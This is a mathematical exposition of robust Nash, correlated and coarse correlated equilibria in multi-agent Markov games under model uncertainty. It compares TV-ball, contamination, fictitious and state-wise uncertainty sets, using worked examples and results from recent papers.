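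$$V^{\dagger}_{i,h}(s)=\max_{\sigma_i}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal U_i}V^{\sigma_i\times\pi_{-i},P}_{i,h}(s).$$

The agent looks for the policy $\sigma_i$ with the best guarantee, where nature picks the worst model for $\sigma_i$ after the agent commits to it. From here on, $V^\dagger$ means this robust value.

An agent's worst-case model when it obeys the device can differ from its worst-case model when it deviates. Suppose two agents play a game that moves after the first stage to state $x$ or state $y$, each with nominal probability 0.5 whatever the agents do. Agent 1's uncertainty set has radius 0.2. In $x$, each agent earns 0.8 if both play A or both play B, and 0 otherwise. The device recommends (A,A) or (B,B) there with equal probability. In $y$, each agent earns 0.5 whatever it does.

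Obeying is worth 0.8 in $x$ and 0.5 in $y$, so nature moves 0.2 of the probability from $x$ to $y$, and the robust value of obeying is $0.3\times0.8+0.7\times0.5=0.59$. An agent that ignores the device earns 0.4 in $x$ and 0.5 in $y$, so nature instead moves 0.2 from $y$ to $x$, and the robust value of deviating is $0.7\times0.4+0.3\times0.5=0.43$.

No single environment produces both 0.59 and 0.43. A deviating agent earns 0.47 if $x$ has probability 0.3, and an obedient agent earns 0.71 if $x$ has probability 0.7, but the robust comparison uses neither figure. The difference $V^\dagger-V^\pi$ therefore does not measure the gain from deviating in the environment the agents actually meet. In the environment that is worst for obeying, however, the best deviation gains at least $V^\dagger-V^\pi$, because a policy's worst case is never better than its result in any one environment.

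### Why memory does not help a deviating agent

The robust value of obeying follows the backward recursion given earlier, with the robust backup in place of the average over next states. The best-response value follows a similar recursion, which also starts from zero after stage $H$. Writing $P^0_h(s,a)$ for the nominal distribution over next states, it is

$$V^{\dagger}_{i,h}(s)=\max_b\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_{-i,h}(a_{-i}\mid s)\Big[r_{i,h}(s,(b,a_{-i}))+\mathcal T_{\rho_i}\big(P^0_h(s,(b,a_{-i})),V^{\dagger}_{i,h+1}\big)\Big].$$

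These two recursions are the robust Bellman equations. The best-response equation covers only deviations that depend on the current stage and state, and it lets nature respond to each joint action. In Wang's definition of $V^\dagger$, by contrast, $\sigma_i$ may randomise and may depend on every past state and joint action, while nature must fix the whole transition model before play begins.

With a separate ball for every stage, state and joint action, memory does not help an agent against a fixed but unknown environment. What happens at one combination gives no information about any other, and the agent never meets the same combination twice in one game because the stage number only goes up. In the crosswind example, by contrast, an error that helps the first move hurts the second by the same amount. The outcome of the first move therefore gives some information about the second, which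 an agent that could still change its plan might use.

Wang uses this to prove that the best-response recursion gives exactly the value in the definition. Let $B_h(s)$ be the numbers the recursion produces. Wang shows that no deviation can guarantee more than $B_1(s)$ and that some deviation guarantees that much.

To show that no deviation can guarantee more, let $Q$ be a model that assigns to every stage, state and joint action a distribution in the ball that attains the robust backup of $B_{h+1}$. The uncertainty set is a product of the balls, so it contains $Q$. Suppose the agent follows any deviation, possibly randomised or dependent on history, and plays $b$ in state $s$ at stage $h$. The device draws afresh at each stage and the agent has not seen its recommendation, so the others' actions follow $\pi_{-i,h}(\cdot\mid s)$ regardless of history. Under $Q$, the agent's expected reward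 plus the expected value of $B_{h+1}$ in the next state is therefore the sum that the recursion computes for $b$. This is at most $B_h(s)$, the largest such sum. Adding these inequalities in expectation over all stages cancels the intermediate terms, so the agent's expected total reward under $Q$ from state $s$ at stage 1 is at most $B_1(s)$.

For the other direction, let the agent play the action that attains the maximum in the recursion at each stage and state. The robust backup is the minimum over the ball, so the agent's reward plus the expected $B_{h+1}$ is at least $B_h(s)$ under every model in the set. Its expected total reward is therefore at least $B_1(s)$. This policy is deterministic, depends only on the stage and state, and is optimal from every starting point. Shi and colleagues allow only deviations that depend on the stage and state, so their definition of a best response gives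 the same value as Wang's.

By the same argument, the order of moves does not matter. The single model $Q$ limits every deviation to at most $B_1(s)$, so the agent would do no better if nature had to reveal its model first. Nature also gains nothing by waiting until it has seen the history and the current joint action, because any distribution it then picks comes from the same ball and the agent's guarantee still holds. Waiting does not hurt nature either, since it can ignore what it has seen and play $Q$. The same reasoning applies to the value of obeying. These results depend on having a separate ball for each joint action. The next section covers sets of other shapes, including some that change with the policy.

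### Robust Nash, CE and CCE

Shi and colleagues define the three robust equilibria by replacing every value in the ordinary definitions with its robust counterpart. A joint policy $\pi$ is a robust CCE if, for every agent $i$ and every starting state $s$,

$$V^{\dagger}_{i,1}(s)\le V^{\pi}_{i,1}(s).$$

A joint policy that satisfies this condition is a robust Nash equilibrium if it is also a product policy. The two sides of the condition are then equal, because the deviations over which $V^\dagger$ maximises include the agent's own part of the product policy.

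A robust CE must also withstand deviations that respond to recommendations. The robust value of the best modification rule follows the recursion

$$V^{\mathrm{mod}}_{i,h}(s)=\sum_b\max_{b'}\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_h\big((b,a_{-i})\mid s\big)\Big[r_{i,h}(s,(b',a_{-i}))+\mathcal T_{\rho_i}\big(P^0_h(s,(b',a_{-i})),V^{\mathrm{mod}}_{i,h+1}\big)\Big],$$

and $\pi$ is a robust CE if $V^{\mathrm{mod}}_{i,1}(s)\le V^\pi_{i,1}(s)$ for every agent and starting state. Nature responds to the action that the agent actually plays, $b'$, and not to the action $b$ that the device recommended.

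The corresponding gaps are

$$\mathrm{gap}_{\mathrm{CCE}}(\pi)=\max_{i,s}\big[V^{\dagger}_{i,1}(s)-V^{\pi}_{i,1}(s)\big],\qquad \mathrm{gap}_{\mathrm{CE}}(\pi)=\max_{i,s}\big[V^{\mathrm{mod}}_{i,1}(s)-V^{\pi}_{i,1}(s)\big].$$

The gap for Nash equilibrium is the CCE gap restricted to product policies. A policy with a gap of at most $\varepsilon$ is an $\varepsilon$-robust equilibrium of the corresponding kind. Because the gap is a maximum over all starting states, a small gap means that the policy is nearly stable from every one of them.

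As in an ordinary game, the CCE gap can be negative but the CE gap cannot, because a coarse deviator gives up the coordination. In the example with states $x$ and $y$, the difference for agent 1 is $0.43-0.59=-0.16$, so the agent loses 0.16 of guaranteed reward by ignoring the device. When the difference is negative, the agent has no profitable deviation, and Wang sets the gap to zero. For a product policy, the CCE gap cannot be negative, since the agent can keep playing its own part of the policy.

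### Which modifications matter for a robust CE

A modification rule could be more complicated than a table of replacements. It could randomise, for example by playing B 30% of the time when A is recommended, and it could depend on everything that has happened so far. *Decentralized Robust V-learning for Solving Markov Games with Model Uncertainty* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines a joint policy as a robust CE if no agent can raise its robust value with any randomised, history-dependent modification.

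They prove that some deterministic rule always does as well as the best randomised one. The proof works backwards from the last stage. Once the agent has received a recommendation, its expected payoff under a randomised rule is an average of the payoffs of the possible replacements, weighted by the rule's probabilities. An average never exceeds its largest term, so the agent does at least as well by always picking the best replacement. The payoff from the last stage then becomes part of the reward at the stage before it, and the argument repeats.

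This step works because each joint action has its own uncertainty ball. The worst-case model can therefore depend on the action the agent actually draws, so randomising gives the agent no protection. Without this structure, a minimum over models is not usually linear in the agent's probabilities, and randomising can sometimes help the agent when the worst-case model must be chosen before the action is drawn.

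If the joint policy depends only on the stage and state and the device draws afresh each time, the modifying agent gains nothing from memory, by the same argument as for a coarse deviation. If the joint policy depends on the past, the best deterministic rule may have to depend on it too. In the first case, an agent with five actions has $5^5=3125$ deterministic rules at each stage and state, but it can find the best one by comparing five replacements for each of the five recommendations.

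Five of the 3125 rules replace every recommendation with the same fixed action. These are the choices open to a coarse deviator at that stage and state, so the best modification is always at least as good as the best coarse deviation. Every robust CE is therefore a robust CCE. Ma and colleagues also show that every robust Nash equilibrium is a robust CE, as in ordinary games. With a single agent, a modification can turn any policy into any other, so a robust CE is a policy with the highest possible robust value.

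### Each state as an ordinary one-shot game

Fix the robust values $v_i=V^{\pi}_{i,h+1}$ that the agents attach to the states of the next stage. At stage $h$ in state $s$, the agents then face a one-shot game in which agent $i$'s payoff for the joint action $a$ is

$$g_i(a)=r_{i,h}(s,a)+\mathcal T_{\rho_i}\big(P^0_h(s,a),v_i\big).$$

Wang calls this the local game. Its payoffs are numbers that already account for the worst case, and the agents' choices at stage $h$ do not change them, since $v_i$ depends only on later stages. Crespi and colleagues describe the same construction for one-shot robust games, where an equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which each player receives their worst-case payoff.

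The backward construction for ordinary Markov games therefore still works when the local games replace the ordinary ones. If every local equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, the resulting policy is a robust Nash equilibrium, and the same holds for CE and CCE.

Each local game has finitely many agents and actions, so it has a Nash equilibrium by Nash's theorem. The construction turns these local equilibria into a robust Nash equilibrium of the whole game, which is also a robust CE and a robust CCE. Ma and colleagues caution that robust Nash equilibria need not exist for every uncertainty set without regularity assumptions, but the construction always works for the separate balls used here.

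The linear programs for CE and CCE also carry over, with $g_i$ replacing the payoff $u_i$ in the inequalities and the number of unknowns and inequalities unchanged. Robust Nash equilibria remain hard to compute, because a one-stage robust game has no transitions and is therefore an ordinary game, to which the PPAD-hardness result for two players applies.

Solving the local games yields a robust CCE, but a robust CCE need not solve all of them. Suppose two agents play the A/B/D game twice with only one state, so nature cannot move probability between states and the radius plays no role. At the first stage the device draws (A,A) or (B,B) with equal probability, and at the second it always recommends (D,D). Obeying gives each agent $1+0=1$. An agent that ignores the device from the start gets at most $0.6+0.2=0.8$, so the policy is a CCE. It does not solve the second-stage local game, because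 either agent would gain 0.2 by abandoning it after the first stage. It is also not a CE, because a modification rule can obey at the first stage and replace D by A at the second, for a total of 1.2.

Solving the local games approximately also gives an approximate robust CCE. Raising some next-state values never lowers the robust backup, and raising all of them by a constant $c$ raises it by exactly $c$. An error of $c$ in the next stage's values therefore causes an error of at most $c$ in the current stage, which adds its own error. If the policy is an $\varepsilon_0$-CCE of the local game at every stage and state, its robust CCE gap is at most $H\varepsilon_0$. With ten stages and local errors of 0.01, the gap is at most 0.1. Wang proves a more general version for learning algorithms, which know the next-stage values only approximately. The bound is then twice the sum of the errors over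 the stages, because the algorithm can misestimate both the value of obeying and the value of deviating.

### Why zero-sum games lose their structure

Nash equilibria are hard to compute, with two-player zero-sum games as the main exception, but this exception generally no longer holds once robustness is added. Shi and colleagues explain that this is because the two agents may have different worst-case transition models. Ma and colleagues describe the uncertainty as a third player that competes with both agents.

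In the earlier contest for a prize of 1, where each agent has a radius of 0.2, the agents' robust values add up to 0.6 when the contest is even. If a joint action makes agent 1 certain to win, agent 1's robust value is 0.8 and agent 2's is 0, so the total is 0.8. Agent 2's probability of winning is already 0 and its nature cannot lower it further, so uncertainty reduces only agent 1's value. Because the total varies with the joint action, one agent's gain need not equal the other's loss. The two would be equal if the total were the same for all joint actions, even if it were below 1.

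The two agents now have a common interest, which they could not have in a zero-sum game. Suppose that each chooses heads or tails, and that agent 1 wins for certain if the choices match and agent 2 wins for certain if they differ. If both choose at random, each wins half the time and has a robust value of $0.5\times0.8=0.4$. If the environment instead picks the winner with even odds, each still wins half the time but has a robust value of only 0.3. Both agents prefer randomness in their own choices to randomness in the environment, because nature can distort only the environment's randomness.

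This is why the efficient methods for zero-sum games generally do not apply. As Wang notes, McMahan, Artiglio and Xie proved in 2024 that computing a robust Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard even in two-player zero-sum games where only the rewards are uncertain. The linear programs for robust CE and CCE do not need zero-sum structure, which is a large part of their appeal.

### A game in which uncertainty adds equilibria

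We can turn the A/B/D game into a two-stage game. In the first stage, the agents choose among A, B and D and earn nothing. The next state records which agents succeeded, and in the second stage each agent earns 1 if it succeeded and 0 otherwise. An agent's nominal probability of success equals its payoff in the original game, which is 1 if the agents match on A or on B, 0 if the agent plays D, and 0.2 otherwise. Without uncertainty, the two games have the same expected payoffs.

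Now both agents have a radius of 0.2. A success probability of $p$ has a robust backup of $\max(p-0.2,0)$, so an agent's payoffs in the local game are as follows, with its own action in the rows and the other agent's in the columns.

| | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| **D** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Take the policy that draws (A,A) with probability 0.4, (B,B) with probability 0.4 and (D,D) with probability 0.2. In the nominal game it was a CCE but not a CE, because an agent told to play D could gain 0.2 by switching to A. In the robust game that switch gains nothing, because A succeeds against D with probability only 0.2, which nature can reduce to zero. An agent told to play A or B also has no reason to switch. The policy is therefore a robust CE, with a robust value of $0.8\times0.8=0.64$ for each agent.

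The robust CE gap shrinks linearly as the radius $\rho$ grows from 0 to 0.2. When the device recommends (D,D), which happens 20% of the time, a player gains $0.2-\rho$ by switching from D to A. The gap is therefore $0.2\,(0.2-\rho)$, which is 0.04 without uncertainty, 0.02 at $\rho=0.1$ and 0 at $\rho=0.2$.

At that radius even the policy that always recommends (D,D) is a robust Nash equilibrium. Both agents are certain to fail under it, and neither can raise its guaranteed payoff above 0 by deviating alone. In the nominal game D was strictly dominated, and either agent could have succeeded one time in five by switching to A. Every ordinary CCE also remains a robust one, because uncertainty lowers every payoff of A and B by exactly 0.2 and leaves the payoffs of D at 0. Obeying an ordinary CCE therefore loses at most 0.2, while always playing A or always playing B loses exactly 0.2 and always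 playing D still earns 0, so no deviation becomes profitable.

The new equilibria appear because nature cannot push a success probability below 0. All options with a success probability of 0.2 or less therefore have the same worst case, and the agents become indifferent among them. With a radius of 1, every option has the same worst case. The robust backup is then the lowest value of any next state, whatever the agents do, so joint actions differ only in their immediate rewards. Wang points out that one can then find an exact robust CCE from the rewards, without sampling the transitions. In the A/B/D version the first stage has no rewards, and with a radius of 1 every joint policy is a robust CE.

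### A game in which uncertainty removes equilibria

In another two-stage game, each of two agents plays "risky" or "safe" at the first stage. An agent that plays safe earns 0.5 immediately. If both play risky, they succeed together with nominal probability 0.8, and success earns each agent 1 at the second stage. If only one plays risky, that agent is certain to fail. Rewards are known, so the safe payoff stays at 0.5 under uncertainty. For a common radius $\rho$ up to 0.8, the row agent has these payoffs in the local game.

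| | Risky | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Risky** | $0.8-\rho$ | 0 |
| **Safe** | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An agent that plays safe when recommended to play risky is guaranteed 0.5. The policy in which both play risky is therefore a robust CCE only if $0.8-\rho\ge0.5$, that is, $\rho\le0.3$. It is also a robust CE and a robust Nash equilibrium exactly when this holds, because the device always makes the same recommendation and so gives the agents no information.

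With $\rho=0.4$, obeying guarantees 0.4 and deviating guarantees 0.5, so the gap is 0.1. For any radius above 0.3, playing safe is better whatever the other agent does. Each agent has only two actions, so the CE and CCE conditions of the local game coincide, and no equilibrium can recommend a dominated action. The only robust CCE is therefore the one in which both agents play safe.

The agents' radii can differ, and one cautious agent is enough to remove the risky equilibrium. If agent 1 has a radius of 0.1 and agent 2 has a radius of 0.4, agent 1 would be willing to play risky with a guarantee of 0.7. But agent 2 prefers the safe 0.5 to a guarantee of 0.4, and once it plays safe, agent 1's risky action is certain to fail.

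Smaller radii keep the risky equilibrium but still change the set of equilibria. Without uncertainty, the game also has a Nash equilibrium in which each agent plays risky with probability 0.625, because the other is then indifferent between $0.625\times0.8=0.5$ from risky and 0.5 from safe. At $\rho=0.1$, risky is worth only $0.625\times0.7\approx0.44$ against this mixture, so the mixture is no longer an equilibrium. In the robust mixed equilibrium, each agent plays risky with probability $0.5/0.7\approx0.71$, which is not an equilibrium without uncertainty.

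Uncertainty can therefore enlarge or shrink the equilibrium set, depending on whether it reduces the payoff from deviating or the payoff from following recommendations. In the A/B/D game, it removed a small chance of success that had tempted an agent to deviate from a bad recommendation. In the risky game, it reduced the payoff that kept the agents cooperating.

Ma and colleagues find a similar sensitivity in a two-stage coordination game, where a parameter $p$ between 0 and 1/2 sets the first-stage transition probabilities. Their uncertainty set is a range for $p$ instead of a ball around each distribution. If the range lies below 10/29 (about 0.345) or covers both sides of it, the only robust CE at the first stage has both agents play their first action. If the range lies above 10/29, the agents play different actions in equilibrium, and any mixture of the two ways of doing so is a robust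 CE. Widening a range that lies above 10/29 to include values below it therefore replaces all these mixtures with an equilibrium that the narrower range did not have.

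## Where the worst case is taken, and how that changes the definition

With a separate ball for every joint action, an agent computes one robust backup per joint action and then averages over the other agents' actions. It could instead average the transition probabilities over those actions first and then take a single worst case. The two orders give different values, and so different best responses and equilibria.

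### Averaging before or after the worst case

Wang shows the difference with two next states, worth 0 and 1, and a radius of 1/2. Two joint actions are equally likely, and one leads for certain to the state worth 0 and the other to the state worth 1. Their robust backups are 0 and 1/2, which average to 1/4. If the agent averages the transitions first, each state has probability 1/2. Nature can then move all of the good state's probability to the bad one, so the backup is 0.

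A small game shows how this affects equilibria. Agent 1 chooses "go" or "stay", and agent 2 chooses "left" or "right". Staying earns agent 1 an immediate 0.1 and leads to the state worth 0. Going earns nothing immediately, but leads to the state worth 1 if agent 2 chose right and the state worth 0 if it chose left. Agent 2 always earns nothing, so it is willing to play right with any probability $z$.

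With $\rho=1/2$, going is worth $z/2$ if agent 1 takes a worst case for each joint action, and $\max(z-1/2,\,0)$ if it averages first. Staying is worth 0.1, so agent 1 prefers to go when $z$ exceeds 0.2 in the first case and 0.6 in the second. If agent 2 flips a fair coin, going is worth 0.25 in the first case, so "go" and the coin flip form a robust Nash equilibrium. In the second case, going is worth 0, so agent 1 would rather stay and the pair is not an equilibrium.

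Averaging first never gives a higher value. If nature changes each transition by at most $\rho$, the average of the changed transitions is within $\rho$ of the average of the nominal ones, so nature can do to the averaged transition anything it could do to the transitions separately. It can also do more, because a distribution lies within $\rho$ of the averaged transition exactly when nature can produce it by changing the individual transitions by at most $\rho$ on average, weighted by how likely each of the others' actions is. In Wang's example, nature leaves alone the transition that already leads to the bad state and redirects the other one completely, for an average change of 1/2. With separate balls, nature could not use the first transition's unused budget on the second.

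If nature can use its whole budget on every transition, the two orders agree. With two outcomes, for example, both give the average success probability minus $\rho$ as long as every success probability is at least $\rho$. More generally, Wang states that the TV backup $\mathcal T_\rho(p,u)$ is convex in $p$. This follows from the clipping formula, which is a maximum over clipping levels of functions linear in $p$.

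### Contamination sets

A different uncertainty set makes the order irrelevant. Jiao and Li (2024), in *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use the contamination model, which they take from Peter Huber's work in robust statistics. Nature may replace a fraction $\theta$ of the nominal distribution $p$ with any distribution $p'$, so the set for each joint action consists of all mixtures $(1-\theta)p+\theta p'$. Nature does the most damage by putting all of $p'$ on the least valuable state, and the backup is

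$$(1-\theta)\sum_{s'}p(s')\,u(s')+\theta\min_{s'}u(s').$$

This is linear in $p$ apart from a constant, so averaging before or after taking the worst case gives the same number. In Wang's example with $\theta=1/2$, both orders give 1/4.

Replacing a fraction $\theta$ of a distribution moves at most $\theta$ of its probability, so the contamination set lies inside the TV ball of radius $\theta$ and is less pessimistic. In the worst case, contamination reduces each success probability by a fraction $\theta$ of its value, while the TV ball allows a reduction of up to $\theta$ itself. The TV ball can therefore reduce a small chance of success to zero, which contamination cannot do unless $\theta=1$.

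This changes which policies are equilibria. In the two-stage A/B/D game, contamination with $\theta=0.2$ multiplies every payoff of the local game by 0.8, so the equilibria are the same as without uncertainty. The policy that recommends (D,D) with probability 0.2 is a robust CE with TV balls of radius 0.2, but not with contamination. Under contamination, an agent told to play D gains 0.16 by switching to A, so the gap is $0.2\cdot0.16=0.032$. Contamination can still remove equilibria when an agent can switch from an uncertain payoff to a certain one. In the game with risky and safe actions, both agents playing risky remains an equilibrium as long as $0.8(1-\theta)\ge0.5$, or $\theta\le0.375$.

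Contamination also preserves much of the structure of two-player zero-sum games if both agents use the same $\theta$. In the contest for a prize of 1, the agents' winning probabilities add up to 1, so with $\theta=0.2$ their robust values add up to 0.8 whatever they do. With TV balls, the total varied between 0.6 and 0.8.

The same holds with several stages. Suppose the two agents' next-stage values $v_1$ and $v_2$ add up to the same number $c$ in every state. With zero-sum rewards, their payoffs in the local game then add up to

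$$(1-\theta)c+\theta\,(\min v_1+\min v_2)=c-\theta\,(\max v_1-\min v_1),$$

which is the same for all joint actions and states. Every local game is thus zero-sum up to a constant, and each agent's own part of a CCE is part of a Nash equilibrium. Jiao and Li's algorithm accordingly finds an approximate robust Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games and an approximate robust CCE in general ones. If the agents had different contamination levels, the total would depend on the joint action and the argument would fail.

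### Fictitious sets

Shi, Gai and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, keep the TV distance but deliberately average first. For a joint policy $\pi$, let $\pi_h(a_{-i}\mid s,a_i)$ be the probability of the others' actions given that agent $i$ plays $a_i$. The averaged nominal transition is

$$\bar P^{\pi}_{i,h}(s'\mid s,a_i)=\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_h(a_{-i}\mid s,a_i)\,P^0_h\big(s'\mid s,(a_i,a_{-i})\big).$$

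The agent's uncertainty set has one ball of radius $\rho_i$ around this distribution for each stage, state and action of its own. They call such sets fictitious. The robust value becomes

$$V^{\pi}_{i,h}(s)=\sum_a\pi_h(a\mid s)\,r_{i,h}(s,a)+\sum_{a_i}\pi_{i,h}(a_i\mid s)\,\mathcal T_{\rho_i}\big(\bar P^{\pi}_{i,h}(\cdot\mid s,a_i),\,V^{\pi}_{i,h+1}\big).$$

The table compares the three sets when success is worth 1 and failure 0. The other agent plays one of two actions with equal probability, and the first column gives the success probability under each. The radius and the contamination level are equal.

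| Success probabilities | Radius or level | No uncertainty | Fictitious set | Joint-action TV balls | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 and 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.64 |

Shi, Gai and colleagues base their choice of fictitious sets partly on behavioural economics. They cite experiments, including work by Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Thomas Palfrey, in which people facing unpredictable opponents first form an expected outcome over the opponents' actions and then allow for risk. With joint-action balls, an agent instead allows for risk separately for each joint action and then averages. The experiments are a reason to use fictitious sets to predict how people play, but a weaker reason to use them when training a program in a simulator.

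Their other argument applies to programs as well. Once the other agents' policies are fixed, each agent faces an ordinary single-agent robust planning problem, with one ball for each state and action, so the model extends the single-agent theory directly. The set also offers some protection against changes in the other agents' behaviour. If the others shift their action distribution by at most $\rho_i$ in TV distance, the averaged transition moves by at most $\rho_i$ and stays inside the ball. In the go/stay game, if agent 2 switches from flipping a coin to always playing left, agent 1's payoff for going falls to 0. The fictitious value of 0 accounts for this switch, unlike the joint-action value of 0.25. The protection covers only the transitions, because the rewards are still averaged under the original policy.

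The drawback is that the uncertainty set depends on the policy being evaluated. In an environment where going always leads to the bad state, even if agent 2 plays right, the averaged transition differs from the simulator's by $z$, the probability that agent 2 plays right. With $\rho=1/2$, agent 1 guards against this environment if $z=0.5$ but not if $z=0.9$, although the simulator and the radius are the same. Whether a joint-action ball contains the environment does not depend on what the agents do.

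An agent's payoff against a mixture of opponents' actions is also no longer the average of its payoffs against each action. A payoff table therefore doesn't fully describe the local game, and the linear programs for CE and CCE don't carry over directly.

### Two ways of writing a coarse correlated equilibrium

One can describe correlated play by a single joint policy or by a distribution $\xi$ over product policies. In the second description, a device draws a product policy and the agents randomise independently according to it. For example, a joint policy that plays (A,A) or (B,B) with equal probability is the same behaviour as an even lottery over two deterministic product policies. Every joint policy can be described this way, because each joint action is a deterministic product policy.

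With joint-action balls, a correlated policy at a given stage can be described as a single joint policy or as a mixture of product policies, and both descriptions give the same CCE condition. If the next-stage values are fixed, each joint action $a$ has a fixed local payoff $g_i(a)$, so a joint policy has value $\sum_a\pi_h(a\mid s)g_i(a)$. This value is linear in the policy, so the average value of several product policies equals the value of their mixture. The same is true when agent $i$ replaces its part with a fixed action.

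This equality fails for fictitious sets. In the go/stay game, let agent 1 always go and agent 2 flip a coin. This is worth 0 to agent 1 as a single product policy, but $\tfrac12\times0+\tfrac12\times\tfrac12=0.25$ as an even lottery over "go, left" and "go, right". The agents' actions have the same distribution in both cases, but the averaged transition includes the coin flip only in the first.

The definition must therefore specify the description, and Shi, Gai and colleagues choose the distribution over product policies. Write $V^{\dagger,\pi_{-i}}_{i,1}(s)$ for agent $i$'s robust best-response value when the others follow $\pi_{-i}$. Their condition for $\xi$ to be a robust CCE is that, for every agent $i$ and starting state $s$,

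$$\mathbb E_{\pi\sim\xi}\big[V^{\pi}_{i,1}(s)\big]\ \ge\ \mathbb E_{\pi\sim\xi}\big[V^{\dagger,\pi_{-i}}_{i,1}(s)\big].$$

### Where the maximum belongs

Read literally, this condition is far too strong. The maximum over agent $i$'s policies in the best-response value is inside the expectation, so the deviating agent may choose a different response to each policy the device draws, as if it had seen the draw.

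For a product policy, $V^{\dagger,\pi_{-i}}_{i,1}(s)$ is at least $V^{\pi}_{i,1}(s)$, so the averages satisfy the condition only if the two values are equal for every policy that the device draws with positive probability. Each of these policies would then be a robust Nash equilibrium, and a robust CCE would be just a lottery over such equilibria.

The paper's learning theorem cannot hold under this literal reading. It guarantees an approximate robust CCE from a number of samples polynomial in the number of agents and in the logarithm of the inverse failure probability. Under the literal reading, some policy in the lottery would be an approximate Nash equilibrium, and a modest number of further samples would identify it. The lower bound that Song and colleagues adapted from Rubinstein rules out finding one with so few samples, even in one-shot games.

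The proof of the theorem puts the maximum outside. It defines the best response as the single policy $\pi_i'$ that does best on average over the draws, which gives the condition

$$\mathbb E_{\pi\sim\xi}\big[V^{\pi}_{i,1}(s)\big]\ \ge\ \max_{\pi_i'}\ \mathbb E_{\pi\sim\xi}\big[V^{\pi_i'\times\pi_{-i}}_{i,1}(s)\big].$$

For a coarse correlated equilibrium, the agent commits to a deviation before the device draws anything, as in Moulin and Vial's original notion. External regret is defined by the same comparison.

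The two readings classify the go/stay lottery differently. Agent 1 gets 0.25 from obeying. If it knows the draw when it deviates, it stays when agent 2 plays left, for 0.1, and goes when agent 2 plays right, for 0.5, which averages 0.3. This exceeds 0.25, so the lottery is not a CCE with the maximum inside. With the maximum outside, agent 1 can only get 0.25 from always going or 0.1 from always staying. Neither beats obeying, so the lottery is a CCE.

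The proof also assumes that nature responds to the current draw without knowing later ones, since at each stage it averages the next-stage values over later draws before taking the worst case. Suppose that states $x$ and $y$ are equally likely, and that a later coin flip makes one of them worth 1 and the other 0. With $\rho=0.2$, nature can lower the agent's expected value to 0.3 if it already knows the result of the flip, but it can't lower the value at all if it doesn't, because both states are then worth 0.5. If nature saw the draws for all stages in advance, the two descriptions of a CCE could differ over several stages even with joint-action balls.

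With the maximum outside and this convention, every standard robust CCE, written as a lottery over joint actions, is also a robust CCE for fictitious sets. In such a lottery $\xi$ draws only deterministic policies, so each averaged transition is the nominal transition of one joint action, and its ball is the joint-action ball. The converse can fail when $\xi$ draws policies that still randomise, like those the paper's learning algorithm produces.

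Shi, Gai and colleagues prove that a robust Nash equilibrium exists for fictitious sets. The earlier existence argument does not apply because the local game is no longer a finite table of payoffs. For fixed next-stage values, an agent's payoff is continuous in everyone's policy and linear in its own, because the averaged transition for each of its actions depends only on what the others do. Its best responses to any product policy therefore form a nonempty convex set. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then gives a product policy in which every agent plays a best response. Repeating this argument from the last stage to the first gives a robust Nash equilibrium of the whole game. A lottery that always draws this equilibrium is a robust CCE.

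The paper defines no robust CE, although Shi, Gai and colleagues' conference poster lists one among the equilibria that exist. A definition would have to specify where to centre the ball when the device recommends $b$ and the agent plays $b'$. The averaged transition would depend on both, because $b$ affects what the agent believes about the others' actions and $b'$ affects the transition. The definition would also have to specify whether the average is over the others' actions given the drawn product policy or given only the recommendation. A robust CE would exist under any definition that counts every robust Nash equilibrium as one.

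### One uncertainty set for the whole state

In a state-wise or "s-rectangular" uncertainty set, nature chooses the rewards or transitions for all joint actions in a state together, knowing the policy but not the actions that the agents will draw. For example, the set may limit the total error across the joint actions, so that a larger error on one leaves less for the others.

McMahan, Artiglio and Xie (2024), in *Roping in Uncertainty*, show that such a game is equivalent to an ordinary game with a penalty on the policies. Take a one-shot game in which agent $i$'s payoffs are $r_i(a)+x(a)$ for an unknown error $x$ in a set $\mathcal R_i$. Its robust value under a product policy $\pi$ is

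$$\sum_a\pi(a)\,r_i(a)-\Omega_i(\pi),\qquad \Omega_i(\pi)=\max_{x\in\mathcal R_i}\sum_a\pi(a)\big(-x(a)\big).$$

A game with such a penalty is called a regularised game. Practitioners often add these penalties to make learning more stable. McMahan and colleagues prove that a policy is a robust Nash equilibrium exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium of the regularised game. Backward induction extends the result to Markov games.

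Suppose a single agent has two actions, each with a nominal reward of 0.6, and the reward errors satisfy $\sqrt{x_1^2+x_2^2}\le0.2$. The penalty is then $0.2\sqrt{\pi_1^2+\pi_2^2}$. Either action alone guarantees 0.4, while mixing them evenly guarantees about 0.459, because both rewards cannot fall by 0.2 at once. If each reward could independently fall by 0.2, every policy would guarantee 0.4.

The two descriptions of correlated play also give different values with fictitious sets, but the inequality is reversed. A policy whose randomness is averaged into the transition is worth at most the average of its parts, whereas with state-wise sets a mixture is worth at least the average. McMahan and colleagues consider only Nash equilibria, so they do not have to choose between the descriptions.

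When transitions are uncertain, the penalty also depends on the next-stage values. For one family of balls with radius $\beta$, the robust value is the nominal value minus $\beta\,\lVert v\rVert_p\,\lVert\pi_h(s)\rVert_q$, where $v$ holds the next-stage values and the norms depend on the shape of the ball. These balls also contain tables whose entries do not form probability distributions, so the penalty can be larger than the loss under any valid transition probabilities. For example, if every next state is worth 1, no transition error can lower the agent's value, but the penalty is still positive. When the uncertainty sets are separate for each joint action, the penalty is an average over joint actions and can be included in the payoffs of the local game.

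Conversely, common penalties correspond to sets of possible rewards. McMahan and colleagues match norm penalties to balls of possible payoff tables. For entropy, which rewards an agent for randomising, the matching set of rewards depends on the policy, so the protection it offers changes with the policy, as it does for fictitious sets.

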